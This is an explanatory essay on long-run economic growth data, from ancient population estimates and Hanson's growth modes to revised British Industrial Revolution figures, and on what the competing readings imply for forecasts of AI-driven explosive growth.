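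Kremer worried about this kind of bias, which he called an implicit model in the minds of those who constructed the data. He thought the atlas was safe from it, because its authors seemed to believe in bursts of growth followed by pauses, and because filling gaps with an exponential would hide acceleration. His argument is reasonable for most of the series. But choosing a low figure for 1 CE because it fits a rising curve lowers estimated growth before that date and raises it afterwards, so at this one point the bias favours Kremer's theory.

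Even if the figures are accurate, population growth did not accelerate steadily. In Kremer's data, population grew 3.4-fold in the last thousand years BCE but only about 1.6-fold in the first thousand years CE. McEvedy and Jones describe one cycle that began with farming and ended around 200 CE, when the Roman and Chinese empires stopped growing, and a second cycle in the Middle Ages.

### Testing the curve before 1700

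Garfinkel fitted Roodman's type of growth equation to the population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1700, leaving out the period when everyone agrees growth sped up. The exponent B, which is zero if growth is exponential, came out between −0.2 and 0.5. When Garfinkel extended the data step by step, B did not clearly exceed zero until the data reached about 1750.

The result depends on how much weight each observation gets. The intervals between the figures range from 50 to 5,000 years, and a growth rate averaged over a longer interval should contain less random noise. When Garfinkel weighted the observations by length, B was above zero for most of the period. This was mostly due to one observation, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without it, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Kremer also weighted by length, using a series that goes back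 a million years, and found that population growth rose significantly with population at every date after 4000 BCE.

Kremer's weighting is the better statistical practice, but it relies heavily on the least certain data. Garfinkel puts little weight on his own regressions for the same reason. The atlas's five figures from 5000 to 1000 BCE reflect a single opinion about how farming spread, although a model can treat them as five observations.

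Roodman objected that Garfinkel was often testing the wrong claim. Kremer's theory in its simplest form has B equal to 1, but growth is still hyperbolic if B is only 0.5. Roodman thought the important test was whether B exceeds 0, because rejecting a B of 1 shows only that Kremer was wrong about the speed. Garfinkel agreed that this test was more important and said the essay had mixed the two, testing whether B was above 0 on the atlas data and whether it was equal to 1 on the archaeological data.

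The objection changes what the regression shows. A range from −0.2 to 0.5 rules out Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, and its upper end is just below the 0.55 that Roodman estimated for output. So the population figures before 1700 are evidence against the strict version of the theory, but they can hardly distinguish Roodman's version from plain exponential growth.

### Counting people from charcoal

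Garfinkel also used radiocarbon dates, which are evidence from outside the atlas. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal or bone from how much is left. Archaeologists have dated many thousands of samples. Each result is a spread of possible years, and researchers add up the spreads for all the samples from a region to get a curve over time. They take a higher curve as a sign of more people, reasoning that a larger population lights more fires and leaves more bones. This gives relative population sizes, such as three times as many people in one millennium as in another.

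The main difficulty is that old material disappears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has yielded 100 samples from 6000 BCE and 300 from 4000 BCE. Without any correction, these counts suggest that population tripled in 2,000 years, doubling about every 1,260 years. But if half of all deposits are lost every 2,000 years, the 100 older samples stand for 200, the population grew only by half, and the doubling time is about 3,400 years. Researchers correct for this loss, but the estimated growth rate then depends on the correction.

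With these corrections, most of the regional curves that Garfinkel examined show a large, fairly sudden rise, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many regions the population then levelled off or even fell, whereas a strictly hyperbolic curve would keep getting steeper. During the few thousand years around each rise, population grew at about the rate usually estimated for 1 to 1500 CE, so growth in that later period may not have been unusual. Garfinkel calls these the best-grounded data available and, judging from the published graphs and summary statistics without a formal test, finds them at least weakly in tension with the hyperbolic hypothesis.

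Christiano did not trust the radiocarbon estimates. People who settle down to farm also build differently and make different things, so the amount they leave behind can jump without a matching jump in their numbers. This is a serious problem because the curves rise just when farming starts. Christiano also noticed that the supposed turning point fell at a different date in each region. If a researcher may place the break wherever the curve bends, two exponentials joined together will fit almost any noisy series, including one produced by a smoothly accelerating process. Garfinkel replied that the rises do share a proposed cause, intensive farming, but said he did not know whether anyone can date its start independently of the growth it is supposed to explain. He gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are nearly useless for choosing between the two views.

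Newberry accepts that archaeology can support estimates for particular regions at particular times but considers the record too patchy for a world total over many millennia. These curves therefore can't replace the atlas. They are better suited to testing whether growth within a region came in bursts. Roodman, whose own model is a smooth curve with random shocks, called this part of Garfinkel's essay his favourite and finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes.

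Genetic evidence has turned out to be less useful. Researchers can estimate past population growth from the age and spread of mutations in living people, and one study Newberry cites found that growth became five times faster with farming. But genetic methods measure effective population size, which reflects how many people contributed to the present gene pool. If one tribe wipes out another and then multiplies, the effective size can fall while the number of people rises. A reader of Garfinkel's essay made this objection, and Garfinkel largely accepted it.

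### What is left without the ancient figures

Christiano accepted Garfinkel's criticism of the population data. He agreed that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for 1 CE would be enough to remove the acceleration, and said the real error could easily be larger. He also tested for acceleration by projecting the later growth rate backwards. If population only doubled between 1 and 1500 CE, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 100 times. That is not far from the 40- to 75-fold rise in the usual estimates, so there would be no sign of acceleration. If population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same calculation gives a 13,000-fold rise, which is impossible.

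Christiano thinks that without this period, forecasters lose one data point in favour of continuous acceleration and return to their priors. He counted the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 1500 as about a third of the evidence for choosing between a smooth curve and a few jumps. Dropping it also removes some evidence against the curve, such as the slow growth in the centuries after 200 CE.

The reply is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the prior, and people's priors differ. Christiano's prior favours the simpler curve, while Garfinkel's comes from economic historians, most of whom describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past.

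The figures after 1500 are better, though Garfinkel warns that they remain guesses for most of the world up to 1800 and are sketchy even for the early twentieth century. He recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. The post-1500 figures pass the test that the figure for 1 CE failed. In Kremer's table, population took about 385 years to double between 1500 and 1700 and about 140 years between 1700 and 1900. If the 1700 figure were too low by 25 per cent, HYDE's uncertainty for that year, the doubling times would be about 235 and 185 years, so growth would still have sped up. But that alone doesn't establish a long-running trend. Garfinkel points out that a series with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2 per cent afterwards would also give a B above zero.

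Ancient data have a much smaller effect on the date of Roodman's explosion, because they can change it only through B. B can be roughly estimated without any figures from before 1500. In De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment, output grew by 0.27 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 3.9 per cent a year between 1950 and 2000. Growth was therefore about 15 times faster in an economy about 50 times larger, which implies a B of roughly 0.69. Starting from 3.1 per cent growth in 2026, output becomes infinite in about 2073, compared with 2084 for Roodman's B of 0.55. De Long's incomes for 1500 to 1700 are themselves back-cast, so 0.69 could easily be too high, but B would have to be below about 0.44 for the date to fall after 2100.

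## Was the Industrial Revolution a break or part of a longer acceleration?

People arguing about AI takeoff agree that growth sped up enormously between 1500 and the twentieth century, but they disagree about whether this was a break from the past or part of a longer acceleration.

Kremer and Roodman treat the Industrial Revolution as part of an acceleration that goes back to the start of farming or earlier. Hanson sees industry as the latest in a series of growth modes, each of which overtook a slower one. Garfinkel leans towards a single slow transition, very roughly from 1500 to 1900, with no clear trend in growth before it. The data from before 1500 are too poor to rule out any of these views.

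### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took De Long's series for world output, replaced its oldest population figures with newer estimates, and looked for a combination of exponential curves that reproduced it. The results below come from the May 2000 version.

The simplest way to combine exponentials is to add them. Suppose an old economy of 1,000 units doubles every 900 years and contains a new sector of 1 unit that doubles every 15 years. For most of the first century, the new sector is too small to notice. After 150 years it has reached 1,024 units, against 1,122 for the old economy, and total output soon grows at nearly the new sector's rate. Total growth accelerates even though each part grows at a constant rate.

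Hanson needed four exponentials to get a good fit this way, and three with a more flexible method that he preferred.

| Mode | Doubling time (four added together) | Largest from | Doubling time (preferred version) | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
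| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The mode that doubles every 58 years has no obvious meaning. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too sudden. The preferred version therefore combines the modes with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is a plain sum. If a is very large, the total is whichever of x and y is larger, so the switch is instant. The closer a is to zero, the more gradual the switch is. Hanson's fit puts a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and better industrial technology often helped farmers.

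The two versions fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

In Hanson's preferred version, the change to industrial growth is more gradual than the word "mode" suggests. With a at 0.094, the growth rate gets a tenth of the way to its industrial level around 1800 and nine-tenths of the way around 2230. That level is about 11.6 per cent a year, which doubles output every 6.3 years. Growth should have been about halfway there by the early 2020s, at 5 to 6 per cent, but it is nearer 3. Hanson's data account for part of the gap, since De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods adds about 0.7 points a year, but most of it remains unexplained. Christiano similarly noted in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the recent slowdown is surprising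 on Hanson's model too.

### From past modes to the next one

Hanson then asked what the next mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. To extend the record, he counted animal brain growth as the mode before hunting, since the largest brain size had doubled about every 34 million years. In the preferred version, hunting was about 152 times faster than brain growth, farming 246 times faster than hunting, and industry 144 times faster than farming. Dividing 6.3 years by each of these numbers gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

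The three ratios agree surprisingly well, but one concerns animals and the others depend on the choice of formula. The same method gives a next doubling time of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years in the version with four exponentials. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19 per cent a year, which falls short of explosive growth. Two formulas that fit the data almost equally well therefore give forecasts of the next doubling time ranging from about a week to four years.

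The forecast is much less sensitive to the ancient population figures. Hanson's estimates start with about 10,000 people two million years ago, followed by half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman objects that the first figure comes from genetic evidence, which measures only effective population size. The second comes from a paper that multiplies a population density by an area and seems to get the product wrong by a factor of about twenty. But using Deevey's older figures only reduces the doubling time for hunting from 224,000 to about 200,000 years, and the next mode would still double in 1.5 to 2.3 weeks.

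The timing is far less certain. Hanson estimated it from how much output had grown under each earlier mode. In the preferred version, this gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, or 2072 if industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also tested both versions on data that stopped in 1900. The four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. Its industrial doubling time of 6.4 years was almost exactly right, though. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a mode.

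Roodman's main complaint is that there is little theory behind the modes. Taken literally, Hanson's model means that our ape-like ancestors already had the beginnings of every later revolution two million years ago, and that industry took longer than farming to grow large enough to measure. Growth in the model depends on the date, whereas in Kremer's theory it depends on the state of the economy. Hanson sensibly suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, but the equations he fitted don't include this condition.

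Roodman later returned to the subject in *Revisiting Hanson's "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes"*. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu, of the research institute Epoch AI, says it is an open question whether the Industrial Revolution's speed-up was a new growth mode or a continuation of the older acceleration.

### Roodman's back-test

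Roodman tested whether the Industrial Revolution could be ordinary noise around a smooth curve. He fitted his equation only to the data up to 1700 and simulated 10,000 paths from there. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes. He then repeated this for other dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only the earlier observations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those dates included 1820. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

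If the equation were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles, and each would be independent of the one before. A single result at the 95th percentile is unremarkable, because the chance of at least one that high among the 14 is about even. But the chance of three in a row above the 90th is about 1 per cent. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

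The pattern of errors matters as much as their size. Roodman's equation treats the random shocks in each period as independent, so one period of unexpectedly fast growth doesn't make another more likely. The actual record has a long run of fast growth followed by a long run of slow growth. When Roodman fitted the equation to the whole series, the percentiles fell at every observation from 1960 onwards. This suggests that the present slow spell will last longer than the equation predicts, and that any explosion will come later. Christiano similarly doesn't trust the equation's probabilities for the date of a singularity, because real shocks are correlated, and he says Roodman doesn't trust them either.

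The test does not rule out every smooth curve. Roodman's equation could include persistent shocks, so that good and bad periods last, and still have growth that rises on average with the size of the economy. The failure should not count in favour of growth modes either, because nobody in this debate has put Hanson's model through the same test. Hanson noted that its remaining errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so they are correlated as well. Roodman argues more generally that anyone who doesn't specify how the errors should behave can claim that any curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline.

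Roodman is open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, but he thinks there is a significant chance that all of those episodes are in the past.

### One slow transition

Garfinkel thinks something held growth back before the Industrial Revolution and then stopped doing so. The economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott published a model of this kind in 2002, in which firms can make the same goods in two ways. The older method needs land, labour and capital, while the newer one needs only labour and capital.

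As in Kremer's model, land is fixed, so a growing population keeps people poor. If land earns a third of output, doubling the workers and capital raises output by only 59 per cent. The older, land-dependent production method and the newer one both improve at a constant rate, but at first the newer one is too unproductive to be worth using. Once it becomes profitable, firms move workers and capital into it, land stops mattering much, and growth rises to a new steady rate. Growth speeds up once, even though a larger economy does not lead to faster invention.

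Garfinkel's best evidence is how local the Industrial Revolution was. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made very little technical progress in the same period. This is hard to explain if large populations drive invention. Countries today also grow at very different rates for reasons that have nothing to do with size. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of its history, and its rapid growth began quite suddenly. Before 1800, every country may have faced barriers to growth that were unrelated to its size.

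Christiano regards the difference between Britain and China as noise. In Roodman's model, chance can move a takeoff by about 500 years, so China's history counts against the model only if China would not have industrialised for many centuries. Garfinkel answers that there is almost a consensus among economic historians that China was not on the way to an industrial revolution. He cites one set of estimates in which the industrial part of its economy shrank by half between 1600 and 1840. Christiano still thinks it likely that China would have been growing rapidly again within 500 or 1,000 years. He may be right, but a theory that allows for so much chance is very hard to test against the history of any one country.

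Another objection is to the theory itself. Garfinkel argues that if the foragers of 10,000 BCE had had a population as large as today's, a slightly modified version of Kremer's theory implies that they would soon have grown faster than we do. He admits that this stretches the theory unfairly. Roodman replies that "technology" in economics includes institutions and culture, which larger populations may improve faster because more societies can try things and copy one another.

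Data from the centuries just before industrialization don't settle the matter either. Christiano thinks a series of three exponentials fits the data after 1500 terribly. Garfinkel replies that there is no reason to expect a transition to look like exponentials added together, especially in world totals, which mix countries at different stages. American crops such as potatoes and maize also reached Europe and Asia after 1500 and probably caused much of the population growth that followed, so a trend that seems to run smoothly through 1500 may partly reflect this one-off shock.

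### Counting parameters and naming causes

Christiano prefers a smooth curve because it has fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Roodman's model has four and Hanson's has eight. A model with more parameters can match any record more easily, so a good match is less impressive.

If a model allows growth to jump once, in any one of 100 centuries, a jump in the eighteenth century gets only a hundredth of the model's probability before anyone looks at the data. To end up as probable as a rival model without this flexibility, the eighteenth-century version has to explain the record 100 times better. Christiano added that people consider jumps only because of a folk sense that farming and industry were revolutions. He thought Garfinkel could not rely on that tradition while dismissing the numbers that come from it.

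Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, found the argument from simplicity only mildly compelling. He could name specific things that plausibly caused the big shifts, while the accounts of smooth growth seemed vague and relied on abstractions such as "knowledge" and "capital". He also thought that most industries grow rapidly at first, level off and often decline, so history as a whole might consist of a few large changes of the same kind. Christiano saw steadier improvement over decades in semiconductors, farming and batteries. Habryka did accept the narrower statistical point, and said he was more confident that there had been some big shifts than that any particular three had led to the present.

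Garfinkel's prior also comes from how differently foraging, farming and industrial economies worked. Nomadic foragers can hardly accumulate capital. Farmers can, but before industry they depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, and goods moved at the speed of wind and animals. Most people were uneducated, and organised research hardly existed.

Christiano found this convincing for the change from foraging to farming, where food that people grow can overtake food that they find. For the Industrial Revolution, he thought Garfinkel's explanation had too many causes. If seven things matter and each changes at its own time, growth should rise smoothly, so a sudden rise needs a reason for them to change together. Garfinkel replied that one can believe they changed within the same few centuries without knowing why, and that historians do link several of them, though he admitted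 that some mystery remains. Christiano's objection seems stronger against a sudden break than against Garfinkel's version, since several linked changes spread over 400 years would look much like a slow transition.

The two sides also differ over how to count past accelerations, which has a large effect on forecasts. World output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, and growth has jumped twice if farming and industry both count as jumps. That is about one jump per eight doublings, or one per 6,000 years. At the current pace, output will double about three more times by 2100, so counting by doublings gives roughly a one-in-three chance of another jump by then, while counting by years gives about one in eighty. Christiano counts by doublings, although he thinks several decades of slowing growth should lower the odds somewhat. Garfinkel's unweighted regressions don't count by doublings.

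Neither years nor doublings are obviously the correct unit. If accelerations come from people having ideas and trading, doublings are better, because far more of both happens during a doubling today than happened in a millennium of slow growth. If accelerations depend on rare accidents, years may be better.

Some economists see smaller and more frequent breaks. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts, not by equal percentages. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, describes an account in which those amounts have changed only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Philippon suggested that such breaks come at random, with a chance of 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, which would make another by 2100 about 30 to 50 per cent likely. But these breaks are much milder than Hanson's, because the percentage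 growth rate starts to fall again after each one. The blog also describes random breaks as unsatisfying, because long-run growth has probably been faster than exponential.

### What each reading implies for AI

If growth follows a smooth curve, the next acceleration should be gradual enough to see coming. Under Roodman's equation, growth that starts at 3.1 per cent takes about 52 years to reach 30 per cent, and it would pass 5 and 7 per cent years before that. On this view, AI would be the latest way for a larger economy to produce more ideas.

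A sequence of jumps does not make another jump less likely, and it may make the next one more abrupt. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. How quickly growth rates would change depends on which past transition the next one resembles. Hanson later described the transitions on his blog as similarly sudden, but his fitted values of the transition parameter *a* are far apart. If the next transition has the low value he found for industry, growth would go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way to its new rate in two or three years. With the value he found for farming, that would take about a month.

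A new growth mode might still be visible before it affected total output. In Hanson's model it starts as a small part of the economy already growing at its eventual speed, so forecasters should look for such a part. In Christiano's AI example, automated production doubles every year or two. It adds about 5 percentage points to growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. He thought even this would probably not be a fast takeoff by his definition, because the automated and unautomated parts of the economy depend on each other.

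The single-transition reading gives the least support to forecasts of explosive growth. If growth sped up because people stopped depending on land, that can't happen again. But the reasoning behind Hansen and Prescott's model could apply to AI. Human labour is now the input that people can't readily make more of, and AI that could replace it would remove that limit much as industry removed the limit set by land. Because this is an analogy rather than a trend, it can't be used to predict when such AI will arrive.

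Garfinkel does not think the episodic view makes another acceleration unlikely. Growth has risen sharply twice, and he says a forecaster who knew only this should put the chance of at least one more rise above 50 per cent, depending on the prior. The estimate has no deadline, so growth could stay steady for centuries first. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses the same history more modestly, to answer people who argue that transformative AI this century would break a pattern of constant growth, and that predicting it therefore requires unusually strong evidence. He thinks either a smooth acceleration or a series of growth modes is enough to answer them, though the modes are a weaker answer. A single transition would still show that growth rates can change greatly, but it would be only one example.

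Christiano said his forecast would hardly change even if he lost every argument with Garfinkel. He concludes from the long-run record only that acceleration may or may not come soon, which is enough for him to reject the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. For anything more specific, he looks at current developments in the technology.

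## When did British growth speed up, and by how much?

British output grew by about 0.7 per cent a year in the early eighteenth century and about 2.4 per cent in the mid-nineteenth, on the figures most economic historians now use, and the acceleration took more than a century. Until the 1980s, the standard estimates put most of it in a single generation around 1800. A forecaster who uses Britain as the precedent for AI would therefore expect a much more sudden takeoff from the older figures than from the current ones.

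Britain's figures deserve more weight than the world totals because no other early acceleration is as well documented. Britain was also the first country to industrialise, so it could not speed up by copying an industrialised country, just as a world economy transformed by AI would have no earlier example to copy.

### Rebuilding output without official statistics

Britain had no official accounts of national output until the twentieth century, so historians have to reconstruct earlier figures from surviving records. One way is to add up what people earned. To estimate total wages in medieval and early modern England, the economic historian Gregory Clark multiplies the average daily wage by 300 working days a year and by 34 per cent of the population, his figure for the share of people who worked. He estimates income from land by applying an index of rents to a fixed 28.24 million acres,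 and has to make educated guesses for housing, livestock and other capital. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, point out that earlier researchers often assumed 250 working days, which would lower the wage total by a sixth.

Historians then have to adjust the total for price changes, and a poor price index can show growth that never happened. As a made-up example, suppose money income rises by 30 per cent over thirty years while prices fall by 10 per cent. Real income then rises by 44 per cent. If the index wrongly shows prices falling by 20 per cent, real income appears to rise by 63 per cent.

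The other way is to measure what each industry produced, such as tons of coal or yards of cloth, and average the growth rates, weighting each industry by its share of the economy. The weights can matter as much as the growth rates. Suppose one modern industry grows tenfold in 45 years while everything else grows by half. If that industry started with 6 per cent of output, total output doubles, growing 1.6 per cent a year. A historian who gave it a weight of 12 per cent would estimate growth at 2.1 per cent a year.

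Knick Harley argued in 1982 that earlier researchers had made a mistake much like this one. Walther Hoffmann had no data for many industries when he built his index of industrial production, so he assumed that they had grown at the average rate of the others. In effect, this raised the weights of cotton and iron from about 6 per cent each to 12.

### From take-off to gradual acceleration

The classic estimates of British growth come from a 1962 book by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, published two years after the economist Walt Rostow described industrialisation as a "take-off". Charles Feinstein used their output figures in 1981 to calculate productivity growth, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts later spent decades revising these numbers. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares Feinstein's results with newer ones. For the years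 before 1855, the newer results use output estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. All figures in the table are per cent a year. The TFP figures count labour and capital as inputs, but not land.

| Estimates | Period | Output | Output per worker (older) or per hour (newer) | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1761–1800 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Older | 1801–1830 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
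| Older | 1831–1860 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Newer | 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Newer | 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Newer | 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Newer | 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Newer | 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| Newer | 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

The older and newer figures differ most for 1800 to 1830. In the older figures, TFP growth jumps from 0.2 to 1.3 per cent a year at the turn of the century. In the newer ones, it stays below 0.3 per cent until 1830 and passes 1 per cent only after 1856. Crafts attributes most of the difference to Deane and Cole's output figures, for which they had corrected money incomes with an unsuitable price index. Output grew by 1.62 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, but hours worked grew by 1.33 per cent a year, so most of the extra output came from extra work.

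Crafts and Harley had separately estimated low growth rates in the 1980s, and their joint 1992 restatement became the standard view. They argued that the famous inventions transformed only a few industries, chiefly cotton and iron, which were too small to raise national output quickly. Harley had noted that cotton, iron and steam together made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing even in the 1840s. The same arithmetic applies in Hanson's growth modes, where a fast-growing sector hardly affects the total until it is large.

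Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, challenged this account with trade data. In David Ricardo's theory of trade, countries export the goods they are relatively best at making and import the others. If only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have imported more of its other manufactured goods. Instead, it exported a wide range of them, from pottery to soap, which suggested that many industries were improving.

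Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, replied with a computer model of the whole economy. In the model, farmland was limited, so each extra farm worker added less food than the one before, and a growing population had to import some of its food. Britain paid for these imports with exports, including goods whose production had hardly improved. Temin (2000), in *A Response to Harley and Crafts*, answered that the simulation makes it possible to believe in narrow progress despite the trade data, but doesn't prove that progress was narrow.

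In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts later conceded that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than the revisers of the 1980s had assumed. Fewer workers therefore moved into industry afterwards, so output per industrial worker must have grown faster to reach the same total, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed.

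Revised data barely changed the national figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, calculates from the Broadberry data that output per worker was 38.4 per cent higher in 1840 than in 1780. The Crafts and Harley estimates imply 39.0 per cent. A forecaster who needs only a national growth rate therefore does not need to resolve the argument about pottery and soap. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reviews recent research and concludes that there was a gradual acceleration and no take-off.

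### Separating productivity from plague

Broadberry and colleagues also extended the record back to 1270 and found slow but steady growth in income per person from the start. That seems to favour a long, smooth acceleration, but income per person can also rise without better methods if the population shrinks, because the survivors have more land each. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, mostly because of repeated plagues. Bouscasse and colleagues tried to remove this effect to find when productivity itself began to grow.

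They start from the demand for labour. As in Kremer's model, land is fixed, so wages fall as the population rises. In the simplest version,

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

where α measures how strongly a larger population lowers wages. Anyone who knows wages, population and α can solve for productivity.

They use Clark's wage series for unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices and averaged over each decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. Population before 1540 is harder to estimate. Clark's finished population series assumes that productivity did not grow between 1520 and 1540, so using it would have meant assuming part of the answer. They instead use an earlier step in his work, a trend calculated from the records of individual villages and manors.

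They estimate α from the Black Death of 1348, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s and skip the 1350s, when the Statute of Labourers tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels. This gives an α of 0.70, so a 1 per cent larger population lowers wages by 0.7 per cent. If the population grows by 10 per cent and wages do not fall, productivity must have risen by about 7 per cent.

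England's wages and population up to the 1630s fit a single curve, with almost no change in productivity. Wages rose as the plagues killed people, then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, as they would if productivity were growing.

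Bouscasse and colleagues allow productivity growth to shift twice. They fix one shift at 1810 and estimate the date of the other, which can fall anywhere between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date is 1600, but their simple model gives only a 59 per cent chance that the shift came before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it came before 1680. A forecaster should therefore take "1600" to mean that the shift probably came by the middle of the seventeenth century, with roughly a one in four chance that it came after 1680.

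They then make the model more realistic in two steps, and each step lowers the estimate of productivity growth.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 per cent a decade | 19 per cent a decade |
| Capital added | 0 | 3 per cent a decade | 16 per cent a decade |
| Capital added, and land allowed to matter less after 1760 | 0 | 2 per cent a decade | 5 per cent a decade |

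Adding capital lowers the figures because some of the extra output came from more buildings, tools and animals. The last step makes a much bigger difference because it drops the other two versions' assumption that land was as important in 1860 as in 1300. Before steam, most energy came from the land, as food for people, fodder for animals and firewood. Energy use in England and Wales rose elevenfold between 1700 and 1850, and coal supplied 96 per cent of the increase.

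Land rents show how much less important land became to production. Labour and capital grew very rapidly after 1760. If land had still been as essential as before, this should have pushed rents up steeply, but they rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent increase in land would have raised output by 0.54 per cent before the Industrial Revolution and by only 0.29 per cent in 1860. These estimates imply that doubling both labour and capital would have raised output by 38 per cent in the earlier period and by 64 per cent in 1860. Growth in labour and capital therefore raised output more, so the model attributes less of the rise in output to productivity growth.

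Bouscasse and colleagues accept that whether to call the move to coal a productivity gain or a structural change depends on how detailed a model one uses. The label doesn't change how fast output grew, but it matters for explaining why growth sped up, because the move to coal is evidence for the kind of transition that Hansen and Prescott modelled. Productivity growth also more than doubled around 1810, so the shift away from land does not fully explain the faster growth.

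The results for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries agree fairly well with Crafts's growth accounting, which starts from output rather than wages. Averaged over longer periods, Crafts's figures give TFP growth of about 1.5 per cent a decade from 1700 to 1800 and 3.2 per cent from 1800 to 1856. His method would give somewhat higher figures if it included land, because counting a fixed input lowers the growth of total inputs, so more of the growth in output is attributed to productivity.

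The estimate of zero productivity growth in England before 1600 is also uncertain. In the simple model, its 95 per cent range runs from −1 to 2 per cent a decade. That range includes the growth of about 0.4 per cent a decade that Kremer's population figures imply for the world between 1200 and 1500. The English data show a clear change in the seventeenth century, but they can't show whether growth before then was zero or just very slow.

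### Objections to the wage method

In *Discussion of "When Did Growth Begin?"*, the economist James Robinson (2023) responds to a draft of the paper and objects to its model of the labour market, which assumes that employers competed for workers and paid them the value of what they added. He considers this a very strong assumption for an economy of customary tenancies, open fields and common land, and offers women's wages after the Black Death as evidence that the market was less competitive. He also finds the paper's date for the start of growth puzzling, since the cold of the Little Ice Age made it an odd time for farming to improve.

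Bouscasse and colleagues reply that underpayment by a constant percentage would not affect their results. If the gap between pay and output narrowed over time, higher wages would look like higher productivity, but they expect that any narrowing was slow and caused little bias. This only partly resolves the problem, because the growth they are measuring is also slow. If employers paid a fifth less than the competitive wage in 1600 and the full amount in 1800, wages would rise by 25 per cent with no gain in productivity. In the preferred version of the model, that would appear as productivity growth of about 0.9 per cent a decade, almost half of the estimated 2 per cent. The bias is probably smaller than this for the building workers they studied, whom they chose because these workers sold their labour more freely than villagers who owed work to a lord.

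Jean-Laurent Rosenthal's slides, *Comments on When Did Growth Begin?* (Hoover Institution, 2023), separate London from the rest of England and list the wage question as one that economic historians still have to settle. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, so a national average may combine a fast-growing capital with a countryside that changed much less.

Estimates of how many days people worked are also uncertain. In Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's series, people worked less after the Black Death and much more from the seventeenth century. With their figures, productivity growth is 3 per cent a decade after 1600 and 6 per cent a decade after 1810, and the date of the first change stays the same. Using other wage series or Broadberry's population figures also changes the results little.

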